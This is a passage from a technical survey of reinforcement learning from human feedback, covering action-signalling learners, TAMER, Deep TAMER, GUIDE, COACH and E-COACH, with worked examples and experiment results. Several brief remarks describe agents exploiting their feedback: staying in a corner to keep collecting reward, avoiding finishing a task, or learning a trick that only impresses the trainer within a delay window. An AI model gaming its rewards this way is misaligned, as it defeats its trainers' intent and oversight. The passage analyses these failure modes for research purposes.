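If teachers use rewards as messages, it makes sense for learners to treat them differently from rewards that occur naturally. Ho and colleagues argued for this in *Social is special* (2017). They distinguish reward from value: honey is rewarding in itself, while opening the jar has value because it leads to honey. A learner normally has to discover that value by experience, but a teacher may already know it and can convey it directly through praise. The learner then treats "well done" as evidence that the action leads to something good, even if it can't yet see what.

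This way of learning has several advantages over treating praise as pay:

- **The behaviour can outlast the praise.** Allen, the student in the previous section, kept writing clearly after his mentor stopped reading his work.
- **One response can cover a whole plan.** A toddler climbs onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny object that his mother knows is a knife. If she scolds him for climbing the chair, he can infer that the counter and the object are off limits too.
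- **Feedback on one action can carry information about others.** If a teacher rewards only the best action, praise for it implies that the alternatives are no better. A plain reward implies nothing of the kind.
- **The teacher has less work to do.** Shaping a reward maximiser means anticipating every loop and punishing enough backward moves to cancel it, which gets harder as the task grows.

A learner can also adopt the teacher's tastes. A girl whose father praises her for sharing her toys may come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. In one study that Ho and colleagues describe, researchers gave children stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, these children still ate more of it than children who had only tasted it. In another study, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to donate their winnings, and two weeks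 later they still behaved as they had been taught.

Learners also seem to think about what a teacher knows. In research that Ho and colleagues review, people took praise badly and criticism well when they believed the teacher already knew their ability. A learner who simply found praise rewarding would not react this way.

The case for a special learning mechanism is still indirect. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested the necessary abilities with rewards and punishments, and much of their evidence concerns how children imitate adults. They also cite the scarcity of animals that teach by reward and punishment. Adult meerkats, for example, give their pups dead or disabled scorpions to practise on, which lets the pups learn but doesn't evaluate what they did. Yet professional trainers teach animals complicated behaviour with food rewards, so a learner can manage without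 the special mechanism if its teacher is skilled enough. Rewards and punishments also cannot be entirely arbitrary as messages. As Ho and colleagues note, a biscuit probably works as a sign of approval because dogs like biscuits, and few people would expect a shock to signal approval.

A learner also has to know its teacher's habits to interpret the messages correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some trainers rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, while others relied mainly on punishment. Silence suggests that the action was wrong if it comes from the first kind of trainer, and right if it comes from the second. In another study, researchers changed what silence meant by giving trainers different instructions. The action-signalling model in Ho and colleagues' experiments treats silence as uninformative, so it would not capture these differences.

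### A challenge from machine teaching

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose the best lessons for a learner whose learning rule is known. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, including Ho, used it to challenge the conclusion that action-signalling learners are the easiest to teach in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2021).

The dog moves along a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. It starts next to the door and returns to that tile whenever it goes through. The teacher has up to 40 steps to teach it to head right from every tile. This is difficult because a dog that goes straight through the door never visits the other tiles. The fastest method is to drive the dog away from the door by punishing right moves or rewarding left ones, then reverse the feedback once it reaches the far end.

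The researchers analysed 305 people, who trained three dogs each. Some dogs were action-signalling learners. The others used Q-learning, a standard model-free method that updates its estimate of an action's value after each step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (f + γ × the best Q in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how much the latest experience counts. In a larger 2020 version, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues had also tested a learner that averages all the feedback received for each action. The table shows the percentage of dogs that learned the full task.

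| Learner | 2021 paper | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 56% | 47–51% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 51% | about 47% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 42% | 35–37% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 28% | 22–25% |
| Action-signalling | 35% | 30–33% |
| Averages past feedback | not included | 26–27% |

Success fell steadily as the Q-learner became more far-sighted. The completely myopic version did significantly better than the action-signalling learner, and was the only Q-learner to differ significantly from it. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect learners to be myopic.

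The two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other. The 2021 sample of 305 matches the combined size of five groups in the 2020 version, so the later paper probably reanalyses part of the same data. The percentages differ at least partly because the earlier analysis left out dogs that learned suspiciously fast.

### How far do the findings conflict?

Both sets of experiments suggest that people struggle to teach a learner that plans far ahead to maximize their feedback. The results conflict over two learners that both ignore future feedback, and the conflict seems to come from how easily each one changes its behavior.

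Suppose a teacher gives a dog three full rewards for going left, then decides that it should go right and gives it one full punishment for going left. With the experiment's settings of γ = 0 and α = 0.9, the Q-learner's value for going left rises to 0.999 and then drops to −0.80, so the dog immediately prefers to go right. The action-signalling learner becomes about 95 percent sure that left is correct, and the punishment only lowers this to 88 percent. It needs four punishments in total before it prefers right. Chuang and colleagues explain its poor results the same way, saying that the teacher has trouble undoing a strong belief once the learner holds it.

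They also held α constant on the grounds that the learning rate makes no difference, but in this example it does. At α = 0.1, the same punishment would leave the value of going left at +0.14, and the dog would keep going left. The 2020 results also suggest that the learning rate matters. Chuang and colleagues showed there that the averaging learner is a Q-learner with γ = 0 and a learning rate that falls with each visit. It succeeded only about half as often as the fast-changing Q-learner, even though both had γ = 0.

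The task also puts an action-signalling learner at a disadvantage. If the teacher wants the dog to go right from every tile, rewarding a step to the left misleads a learner that treats reward as a sign of the correct action, and the learner will be slow to unlearn that lesson. Ho and colleagues' garden task requires no such reversal. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks and participants differed, and that further work must establish how widely their result applies.

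Their results also may not reveal people's expectations as directly as they suggest. They proved that an ideal teacher could teach all these learners equally fast, and inferred that any differences must come from what human teachers assume. But the ideal teacher could give rewards of any size, while the participants' slider only went from −1 to 1. Some learners may really have been harder to teach within those limits.

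### Other evidence

Some work on algorithms fits these findings. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Loftin and colleagues designed learners that treat feedback as a category and account for the trainer's strategy. These learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes human feedback from ordinary reward, but favours representing the feedback as advantage.

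Teachers who can use words also describe the task and give instructions, as well as evaluate. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played ten games each, with one person teaching the other through written messages. Teachers evaluated the learner's behaviour in 63 percent of games, described what was good or bad in the task in 34 percent, and gave direct instructions in 6 percent. They tended to start with descriptions to correct particular mistakes, then move to evaluation as the learner's score improved.

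## How does an agent learn when it acts only on the next piece of feedback?

Chuang and colleagues' results suggest that people find it easiest to teach a learner that ignores future feedback. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is a well-known learner of this kind. Knox and Stone introduced it in *TAMER* (2008) and extended it to delayed feedback in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A TAMER agent learns to predict how its trainer will respond to each action, then takes the action it expects the trainer to rate most highly.

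### From key press to action

The trainer watches the agent on a screen and has one key for praise (+1) and one for criticism (−1). At every time step, the agent goes through the same loop:

1. It checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the last step.
2. If so, it divides the credit for that press among its recent actions.
3. It compares the press with what its model predicted for those actions, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
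4. It uses the model, written Ĥ(s, a), to predict the trainer's response to each action now available, and takes the one with the highest prediction.

If the trainer has not pressed a key, the agent skips the second and third steps, because the trainer may be distracted or may have stopped training.

The second step is necessary because people take time to react. Knox and Stone assume that each press is aimed at a single action, and that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds. They then choose a curve f that describes how likely each delay is. The credit for a time step is the probability that it contained the action the trainer meant:

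credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the period the step lasted, with x in seconds before the key press

One of their tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to climb a hill. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action separately. Knox and Stone treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a key press arrives just as a step ends, the credit works out as follows:

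| Time step (ms before the press) | Overlap with the 200–600 ms window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–150 | none | 0 |
| 150–300 | 100 ms | 0.25 |
| 300–450 | 150 ms | 0.375 |
| 450–600 | 150 ms | 0.375 |
| 600–750 | none | 0 |

Suppose the model keeps a separate number for each combination of state and action, all starting at 0. Its prediction for the press is the sum of these numbers weighted by credit, which is also 0, so praise of +1 produces an error of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, each number changes by 0.5 × error × credit. The number for the most recent of the three credited actions rises to 0.125, and the other two rise to about 0.19.

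The agent cannot tell from one press which of the three actions the trainer liked. Suppose it was the middle one, and the car later repeats that action in the same state, with different actions before and after it. If the trainer praises it again after the same delay, the model predicts 0.375 × 0.1875 ≈ 0.07, the error is 0.93, and the number for that action rises to about 0.36. The numbers for the other two original actions do not change. With repetition, the action that the trainer meant gets a higher number than the others.

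### Why this is supervised learning

The Q-learning rule in the previous section moves an action's value towards f + γ × (the best Q in the next state). The second part of that target is the agent's own estimate, which starts out wrong and keeps changing as the agent learns. At γ = 0 it disappears:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × f

The agent has a list of situation-action pairs, each labelled with the trainer's response, and has to predict the label. Designers can use any standard method for fitting predictions to data, provided it can keep updating as the trainer's standards change.

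Ĥ only has to rank the actions in the same order as the trainer would, so its predictions do not have to be accurate. In the example above, the praised action has a value of only 0.36 after two full rewards, but the agent will choose it as long as the alternatives are lower.

Reinforcement learning agents usually have to try some actions at random to discover better ones. Knox and Stone found that TAMER agents could do without this, because a trainer who dislikes an action keeps punishing it until the agent predicts better feedback for another action and tries that instead. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

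### The trainer has to supply the foresight

In Mountain Car, the car sometimes has to drive away from the goal to build up momentum. A TAMER agent will learn to do this only if its trainer praises it for driving away. Knox and Stone rely on trainers to account for an action's long-term effects in their feedback.

Shah and colleagues tested this dependence in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. TAMER performed poorly when the feedback was the task's immediate reward, but learned well when the feedback indicated whether each action was right. These tests show what happens if the trainer doesn't think ahead, but they don't measure how often people train this way, because formulas generated the feedback. Shah and colleagues cite experiments by Ho and colleagues as evidence that people do not usually give immediate reward as feedback.

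### Fast learning with a low ceiling

In the 2009 experiments, nine people trained agents to play Tetris, where an action was the final placement of a falling piece. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program a computer. Knox and Stone compared the results with published figures for programs that learned from the game's score:

| Method | Lines cleared per game by the third game | Best average | Games needed for best average |
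|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | no learning before game 100 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | no learning before game 100 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | no learning before game 500 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the other programs, but the best of them eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. TAMER's simple linear model may also have limited its play.

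The results for Mountain Car were less dramatic. Nineteen people trained agents, which Knox and Stone compared with Sarsa, a standard method that learned from the task's own reward. In the first five attempts, TAMER beat a version of Sarsa tuned for learning over twenty attempts, and after that the two did about equally well. Results varied greatly by trainer. The five best trainers' agents consistently beat Sarsa, while the five worst trainers' agents ended up somewhat behind it. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

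### Earlier systems were short-sighted too

Other researchers had also given their agents short horizons, though less extreme ones. When a programmer writes the reward function, γ is rarely below 0.9. In their later work on discounting, Knox and Stone found lower values in most systems that learned from people. Cobot, a software agent in a text-based online community, used 0.7. A simulated cooking task and a robot-teaching system used 0.75, and two other systems used 0.9.

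The system mentioned earlier, with γ = 0.99 and five-millisecond steps, was one of the most short-sighted, although its high γ made it look like an exception. Over the 800-millisecond steps that Knox and Stone used in one of their own tasks, the same rate of discounting would correspond to a γ of about 0.2.

Nobody had pointed out this pattern before. Knox and Stone got the discount factors for three of the publications by writing to the researchers, so some designers may not have thought the choice important enough to report. Knox and Stone then tested whether the choice was justified, using VI-TAMER, a version of TAMER that plans over the predicted feedback.

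### What it costs to direct every step

A greedy agent learns which actions its trainer likes but not the purpose of the task, so the trainer has to direct every step. One of Knox and Stone's tasks has 30 squares, and the shortest route to the goal takes 19 moves. To follow that route, a TAMER agent needs a model that ranks the right move first in each of the 19 squares.

A model that generalises can reduce this work. The Tetris trainers did not have to judge every possible arrangement of blocks, because the model learned from features that different arrangements share. But generalisation only extends the trainer's judgments to similar situations. The agent still does not learn the reasons for those judgments, so it may have little basis for choosing an action when a situation is really new.

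### TAMER with deep networks

The original TAMER used a linear model, which was too simple to learn from raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network, which they tested on the Atari game Bowling. They first trained part of the network to compress two game images from 51,200 numbers to 100, so human feedback had to train only the small remaining part. The agent also stored each piece of feedback and learned from it repeatedly.

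Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a ten-minute practice session. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' own scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after fifteen. Six of the nine agents ended up outplaying their trainers. A trainer who directs every step therefore doesn't need to do the task well, as long as they can recognise good play. The training took frequent feedback, with trainers giving about 1,000 signals per session, or roughly one a second.

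The game also exposed a problem with credit assignment, because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the important actions. A delay curve Knox and Stone suggested in 2009 gives such long delays a combined probability of only about 1 percent, so the throw would get almost no credit. Warnell and colleagues instead treated all delays from about 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely, which puts more than half of the probability on delays of two to four seconds. Agents learned better this way, though the comparison involved only nine trainers with one curve and eight with the other.

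Waiting for the pins to fall makes the trainer's job easier, because the trainer can judge the result instead of predicting where the ball will go. The wide window applies that feedback to the throw, so the agent, though still greedy, can learn from consequences several seconds away. But this weakens the protection that Farquhar and colleagues wanted when they required a judge to give approval before seeing the outcome. An agent trained this way could learn a trick that takes several steps, provided that it impresses the trainer within four seconds.

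### Feedback as one reward among several

More recent systems often treat feedback as ordinary reward again. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people trained agents by moving a mouse up and down a scale while watching them act. The agent added this rating to the task's own reward at each step and planned over the total with γ = 0.99. One reason for this design is that a TAMER-style rating is already meant to cover an action's long-term effects, so it is hard to combine with a reward for a single step.

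In the harder tasks, finding treasure in a maze and catching an opponent at hide-and-seek, the success rate after ten minutes of feedback was up to 30 percent higher than with the same algorithm without a trainer, and up to 50 percent higher than with an adapted version of Deep TAMER. In a bowling game, all the methods performed about equally well.

However, the comparison between GUIDE and Deep TAMER does not show that planning over feedback is better than using it greedily. GUIDE also received +10 for reaching the target and −1 for each step, so it was rewarded for finishing regardless of the trainer's feedback. The Deep TAMER version learned from human feedback alone, and its trainers gave separate good or bad signals instead of continuous ratings. To isolate the effect of planning, researchers would have to give both agents the same information and change only the discount factor γ.

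### When ratings change or come late

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed the ratings from GUIDE and found that people often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They suggest that trainers first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal. Fatigue and inattention could produce similar inconsistencies, but a learner should respond to them differently than to a change in standards. Giving recent ratings more weight helps if standards have changed, but not if the trainer has become tired.

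Ji and Chen compared ratings only within five-second windows, because the trainer's standard probably stays about the same for that long. Ten ratings in a window yield 45 comparisons, and differences of less than 5 percent of the scale count as ties. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to continue training the agent after the trainer left, for another 15 minutes in the bowling game and 50 minutes in the other two tasks.

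With the 15 trainers who had scored highest on cognitive tests, this worked better than predicting the raw ratings in all three tasks. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse at finding treasure. A version that combined the judgments of 50 separate models, one per trainer, performed best in both groups. In the maze tasks, it beat a detailed reward function written by experts. These agents still planned over the learned reward, so the improvement came from cleaner feedback, not a shorter horizon.

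Other researchers are trying to do without deliberate feedback. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) proposes guiding a robot with changes in blood flow in an observer's brain, so the observer doesn't have to speak or move. This signal also arrives late, because blood flow takes several seconds to respond to brain activity.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) examines late responses in a different kind of training, in which an expert takes control when the agent makes mistakes. If a robot veers off its path and the expert steps in just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid the tree but not to stay on the path. Experts in the experiments were sometimes slow to react and sometimes waited to see whether the agent would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect people to intervene later as they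 come to trust an improving agent, which would make any fixed delay curve less accurate over time.

In this method, the expert estimates roughly how late each intervention was. The agent then learns a cost for each action from comparisons between stretches of behaviour that led to a takeover and stretches that did not. It learns to copy the expert while keeping the predicted cost of its current action low. As in TAMER, it does not add up future costs. In simulated driving and humanoid control, the method reduced crashes without making the agents worse at their tasks, and outperformed methods that ignored the delays.

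## What if feedback judges the learner's current behaviour?

TAMER learns what its trainer thinks of each action, so it works best if that opinion stays roughly the same. But a trainer who compares each action with what the learner usually does will judge the same action differently as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give feedback this way, then designed an algorithm for such feedback, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans).

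### The same step after good and bad behaviour

People recruited online taught a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. "Bad" dogs walked straight across the green tiles, "alright" dogs avoided them but took a detour, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. Participants saw examples of all three and were told which kind they had. After every step they set a slider that ran between scolding with a mild shock and praise with treats, which the researchers scored from −50 to 50.

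Each participant watched three walks. The dog followed a script and took the "alright" route on the third walk whatever the participant had done, so only the first two walks differed between groups. The table shows the feedback for the first step of the third walk.

| Behaviour in the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
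| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People therefore tended to reward the step if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but those trainers may have been tired. Tiredness would not explain why one group rewarded a step that the other two punished.

In the first group, the mean feedback was well below the median, so some participants must have punished the step quite heavily even though the dog had improved.

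### Three strategies from one formula

MacGlashan and colleagues connect this result to three strategies from behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology behind much professional animal training:

- **Diminishing returns:** the trainer gives less and less praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. The trainer then has less to do, and doesn't have to announce when training is over.
- **Differential feedback:** bigger improvements earn more praise, and bigger lapses more punishment. This tells the learner which changes matter most.
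- **Policy shaping:** the trainer praises an imperfect action while it is an improvement, then punishes it once the learner can do better. The learner always has a direction in which to improve, even if it is far from the best behaviour.

All three follow from advantage, the difference between an action's value Q and the value V of what the learner usually does. Suppose a learner has three actions with Q-values of 1, 2 and 3, and already behaves perfectly everywhere else, so these values stay fixed. V is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the learner takes each action.

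| The learner nearly always takes | V | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the worst action | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| the middle action | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| the best action | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The first row shows differential feedback, because the best action earns twice as much praise as the middle one. The middle column shows policy shaping, because trainers give the middle action +1 if their learner usually does worse and −1 if it usually does better.

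To see diminishing returns, suppose the learner takes the best action with probability p and the worst one the rest of the time. Then V = 1 + 2p, and the advantage of the best action is

3 − (1 + 2p) = 2(1 − p)

The advantage of the right action is 2 at the start of training, 1 when the learner chooses it half the time, 0.2 when the learner chooses it nine times in ten, and 0 when the learner always chooses it. The advantage of the middle action is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of choosing the right action, so feedback on the middle action changes from praise to punishment when p passes one half.

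The dog study fits this formula only partly. The third walk corresponds to the middle action, so the formula predicts praise after bad behaviour, no feedback after "alright" behaviour and punishment after good behaviour. But people punished the dog that had been "alright" all along at least as much as the one that had got worse. They may have been annoyed that it had ignored their feedback on two earlier walks. The study is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's current policy, but weaker evidence that advantage is the right formula.

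### Putting a person in the critic's place

COACH adapts the actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning program with two parts. The actor is the policy, with adjustable parameters θ that determine how likely each action is. The critic estimates how good the actor's situation is, and after each step it calculates how much better or worse things went than expected. If its estimates are accurate, the result equals the action's advantage on average. If people's feedback is already a kind of advantage, a person can replace the critic.

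After each step, COACH changes the parameters by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

Here f is the person's feedback, α is the learning rate, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely in state s. Dividing by π(s, a), the action's current probability, compensates for common actions getting more updates.

Suppose three actions are equally likely, each with its own parameter, and α is 0.05. Feedback of +1 raises the probability of the chosen action from 33.3 to about 34.5 percent, and feedback of −1 lowers it by about the same amount. Feedback of 0 changes nothing, so when a trainer stops praising a reliable learner, the silence leaves the learner's habits intact, as the trainer would want.

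The convergence result requires the average feedback to satisfy

E[f] = Qπ(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any number that depends on the state but not on the action. Advantage meets this condition, with v equal to V, and so does Q itself, with v equal to 0. In the example with three equally likely actions, feedback of 1, 2 and 3 produces the same average change as feedback of −1, 0 and +1, because adding the same amount to every action's feedback cancels out. If the condition holds, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

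This basic rule has no discount factor and never adds up future feedback. But Q includes the long-term consequences of an action, so each update still improves long-run performance. As with TAMER, the trainer has to supply the foresight. The trainer also has to know what the learner usually does, which they can only estimate by watching it.

### Late feedback and long memories

To use COACH on a robot, MacGlashan and colleagues had to allow for reaction time. Where TAMER spreads credit over a range of possible delays, COACH applies feedback to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It then extends some of the credit further back with an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions:

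new trace = λ × old trace + ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

Δθ = α × f × trace

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the record fades. An action taken k steps before the one the feedback targets gets λᵏ times as much credit. COACH can keep several traces with different values of λ, so a trainer can choose whether to comment on the latest action or on a whole sequence.

With eligibility traces, COACH does not entirely ignore future feedback, because each action gets credit for the feedback that follows it, discounted by λ instead of γ. This does little harm if the feedback is advantage, since later advantages average zero. But if the trainer praises every correct step equally, a long trace adds up the praise, and COACH starts to behave like an agent that plans to maximize total praise.

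### How old praise causes drift

A learner can stop taking the best action even if its trainer never changes their mind about which action is best. Suppose a learner choosing among the same three actions stores one number for each, moves that number halfway towards each new piece of feedback, and takes the action with the highest number. Early in training, when it usually took the worst action, it stored +1 for the middle action and +2 for the best one, so it now takes the best action.

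Once the trainer expects the learner to choose the best action nine times in ten, that action earns only +0.2. Its stored score falls from 2 to 1.1 after one such response and to 0.65 after a second. The middle action still has its old score of 1, so the learner switches to it. The trainer responds with −0.8, the middle action's score drops to 0.1, and the learner goes back to the best action. The trainer has had to teach the learner to prefer the best action twice, because the learner treated mild praise as evidence against that action.

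The two scores are not comparable, because the trainer gave them at different times and judged them against different behaviour by the learner. If all the scores were up to date, choosing the highest would work, since the action with the greatest advantage always has the greatest Q. Shah and colleagues therefore argue that TAMER should cope with advantage feedback if it can keep up as the feedback changes. It has trouble when it relies on an old score for an action it hasn't tried in a while.

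COACH avoids this problem because any praise, however faint, makes an action more likely. But it doesn't protect against a trainer who gradually lowers their standards. If an owner stops minding that the dog halts at the doorstep and begins to praise it for getting that far, COACH will learn to halt there, because it keeps no record of what the owner used to want.

### A test with three kinds of feedback

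MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning in a simulated grid of 8 by 5 squares. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the other end of the same row, but the six squares in between were forbidden. Formulas generated three kinds of feedback:

- **Task feedback** was +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden square and 0 otherwise.
- **Action feedback** added +1 for every correct move.
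- **Improvement feedback** was the advantage of each move under the learner's current policy.

The researchers ran each combination 99 times and ended any attempt that took more than 1,000 steps.

| Feedback | Q-learning (γ = 0.99) | TAMER | COACH (no trace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | learned well | could fail to learn | performed poorly |
| Action | performed poorly, because it avoided finishing | performed best | almost as good as TAMER |
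| Improvement | struggled for most of training; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | performed best |

Each learner did best with the feedback that suited it, but COACH also did well with action feedback. With a trace of λ = 0.9, it learned reasonable behaviour from task feedback too, though more slowly than Q-learning. COACH would therefore be the safer choice for a trainer who doesn't know which kind of feedback to give.

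The 29 percent failure rate may not apply to TAMER as Knox and Stone designed it. The update rule that MacGlashan and colleagues print for TAMER adds each piece of feedback to a running total, while the original rule moves a prediction towards the feedback. Early praise would affect a running total for longer than it would affect a prediction.

### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the researchers, used a Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. Feedback of +1 or −1 used a trace with λ = 0.95, so an action one second earlier got about a fifth as much credit as the latest one. Feedback of +4 used λ = 0.9999, so even an action two minutes earlier got about 70 percent as much credit as the latest one.

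The robot learned all five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes:

- In **push–pull**, it approached a pink ball when the ball was far away and backed off when it was near.
- In **hide**, it backed away from a nearby ball and turned away from a distant one.
- In **ball following**, it went to the ball.
- In **alternate**, it went back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. The trainer taught it to approach each object and then turn away, one object at a time, then put out both.
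- In **cylinder navigation**, it went to the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to follow the ball, used the ball as a lure to lead it to the cylinder, then gave one +4 reward for the whole journey. Animal trainers use lures in the same way.

With TAMER, the robot learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. It tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones, so the trainer had to repeat them. In "alternate", it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball during training with the cylinder. It could not learn from the lure because TAMER had no way to apply one reward to a long sequence of actions.

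The researchers also set up a situation in which praise made TAMER unlearn a correct behaviour. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal, and then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot stayed still as it should, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then drove forward. The single reward was much less than TAMER had predicted for staying still, so TAMER lowered that prediction until driving forward looked better.

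These results show that COACH can work on a real robot with noisy camera images, but the trainer was an expert using the strategies COACH was built for, so we can't tell how well an ordinary owner would do. The convergence result also doesn't strictly apply to the robot, because it used a variant of the update rule that changes the preference for each action directly.

### E-COACH and the missing discount factor

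People may not always give advantage feedback. Shah and colleagues found that COACH can settle on a poor policy if people instead give ordinary reward or mark actions as right or wrong. They object that COACH leaves out the discount factor γ, so it acts as if γ were 1.

They illustrate this with an agent choosing between two paths. The left path gives a reward of 4, then 10. The right path gives 10 immediately, then nothing. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. An agent that ignores discounting always goes left, so at γ = 0.3 it would get 7 instead of 10.

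The example assumes that the trace does not fade. If λ were equal to γ, COACH would discount the second reward correctly and choose the right path. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that λ can discount later rewards, but point out that γ also gives late decisions in an episode less weight than early ones, which λ cannot do. This difference matters most when one set of parameters controls many decisions, because improving a late decision can then make an early one worse.

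Their repaired version, E-COACH (Episodic COACH), starts a new trace in each episode, does not let it fade, and multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They proved that it converges for all three kinds of feedback:

- With **reward feedback**, every action ends up with credit for the discounted total of all the rewards that follow it, which is the quantity the agent should maximise.
- With **right-or-wrong feedback**, the proof assumes, as mentioned earlier, that the steps go on forever.
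- With **advantage feedback**, the later terms average zero, which leaves only the advantage of the action itself.

As with COACH, the proofs for E-COACH guarantee at most a local optimum. E-COACH could also stop at a saddle point, where the updates average zero even though the policy is not optimal.

The repair has two drawbacks. Feedback late in a long episode has almost no effect. At γ = 0.99, if a robot acts every 33 milliseconds, feedback received after ten seconds has only about 5 percent of the weight it would have had at the start. More seriously, E-COACH adds up all the feedback it gets, so praise for every step can give it the same incentive to stay outside as Fido has. COACH with a short trace performs badly with sparse rewards but is much less open to this kind of exploitation.

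Shah and colleagues also tried advantage feedback in their 10-by-10 grid. TAMER had difficulty with it, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' test, but Q-learning seemed to handle it well. This may not contradict the 14 percent failure rate, because Shah and colleagues ran each learner only ten times, and at that rate ten runs would include no failures about 22 percent of the time. They have no proof that Q-learning converges with advantage feedback. The policy and the feedback have to settle together, because each changes the other. Shah and colleagues suggest that gradually lowering the learning rate might help.

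*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* extends this question to other training signals that depend on what a learner can already do. For example, bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations shrink as those situations become familiar. It remains unclear whether treating such signals as ordinary reward makes learning unstable.

### COACH with deep networks

MacGlashan and colleagues had to design the robot's visual features by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced Deep COACH, which learns from raw images with a neural network. As with Deep TAMER, they trained most of the network in advance, using 10,000 images of the environment. They also kept the policy's action probabilities fairly even, so that a few signals from the trainer could change which action was most likely.

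Two of the researchers trained agents in the video game Minecraft. The agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room in one task and patrol the edge of the room clockwise in the other. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than a hundred feedback signals. The original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, regardless of the feedback it received. Deep TAMER learned to reach the block, but on patrol it stopped often and sometimes turned left and right in a loop.

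The patrol task is hard to teach with fixed rewards. Arumugam and colleagues point out that a conventional agent rewarded at each corner would stay in one corner and keep collecting the reward. Their trainers responded to what the agent was doing and gave almost no feedback once it patrolled properly.

Deep COACH stores feedback and learns from it repeatedly, which brings back part of the problem that COACH avoided. To correct for changes in the policy, it multiplies each stored update by the action's present probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If an action has gone from 30 percent to 3 percent, its old feedback counts for only a tenth as much. But the correction doesn't change whether the feedback was praise or punishment. If the trainer praised the middle action when the learner was performing badly, that feedback still counts as praise, although the trainer would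 now punish the same action.

This may have contributed to the lapses that Arumugam and colleagues saw late in training, when the agent briefly cut across the room after updates from stored experience. Deep COACH nearly always recovered after a few more updates. In some Deep TAMER trials, the forgetting was permanent.

### Keeping track of what the feedback was about

Several papers from 2025 deal with stored feedback in other ways. Ji and Chen compared ratings only within five-second windows because people often scored nearly identical behaviour differently at different times. This inconsistency could come from changing standards or random error. However, their agents did worse when they compared ratings from the whole session instead. Random error alone would affect short and long comparisons equally, so this suggests that at least part of the inconsistency comes from a gradual change in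 standards.

Another approach is to record which policy produced the behaviour. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, PPL, that adds these labels for agents that learn from comparisons between two stretches of behaviour. Without these labels, a learner that assumes every example came from an expert may see a clumsy policy waste a good position and conclude that the position was bad.

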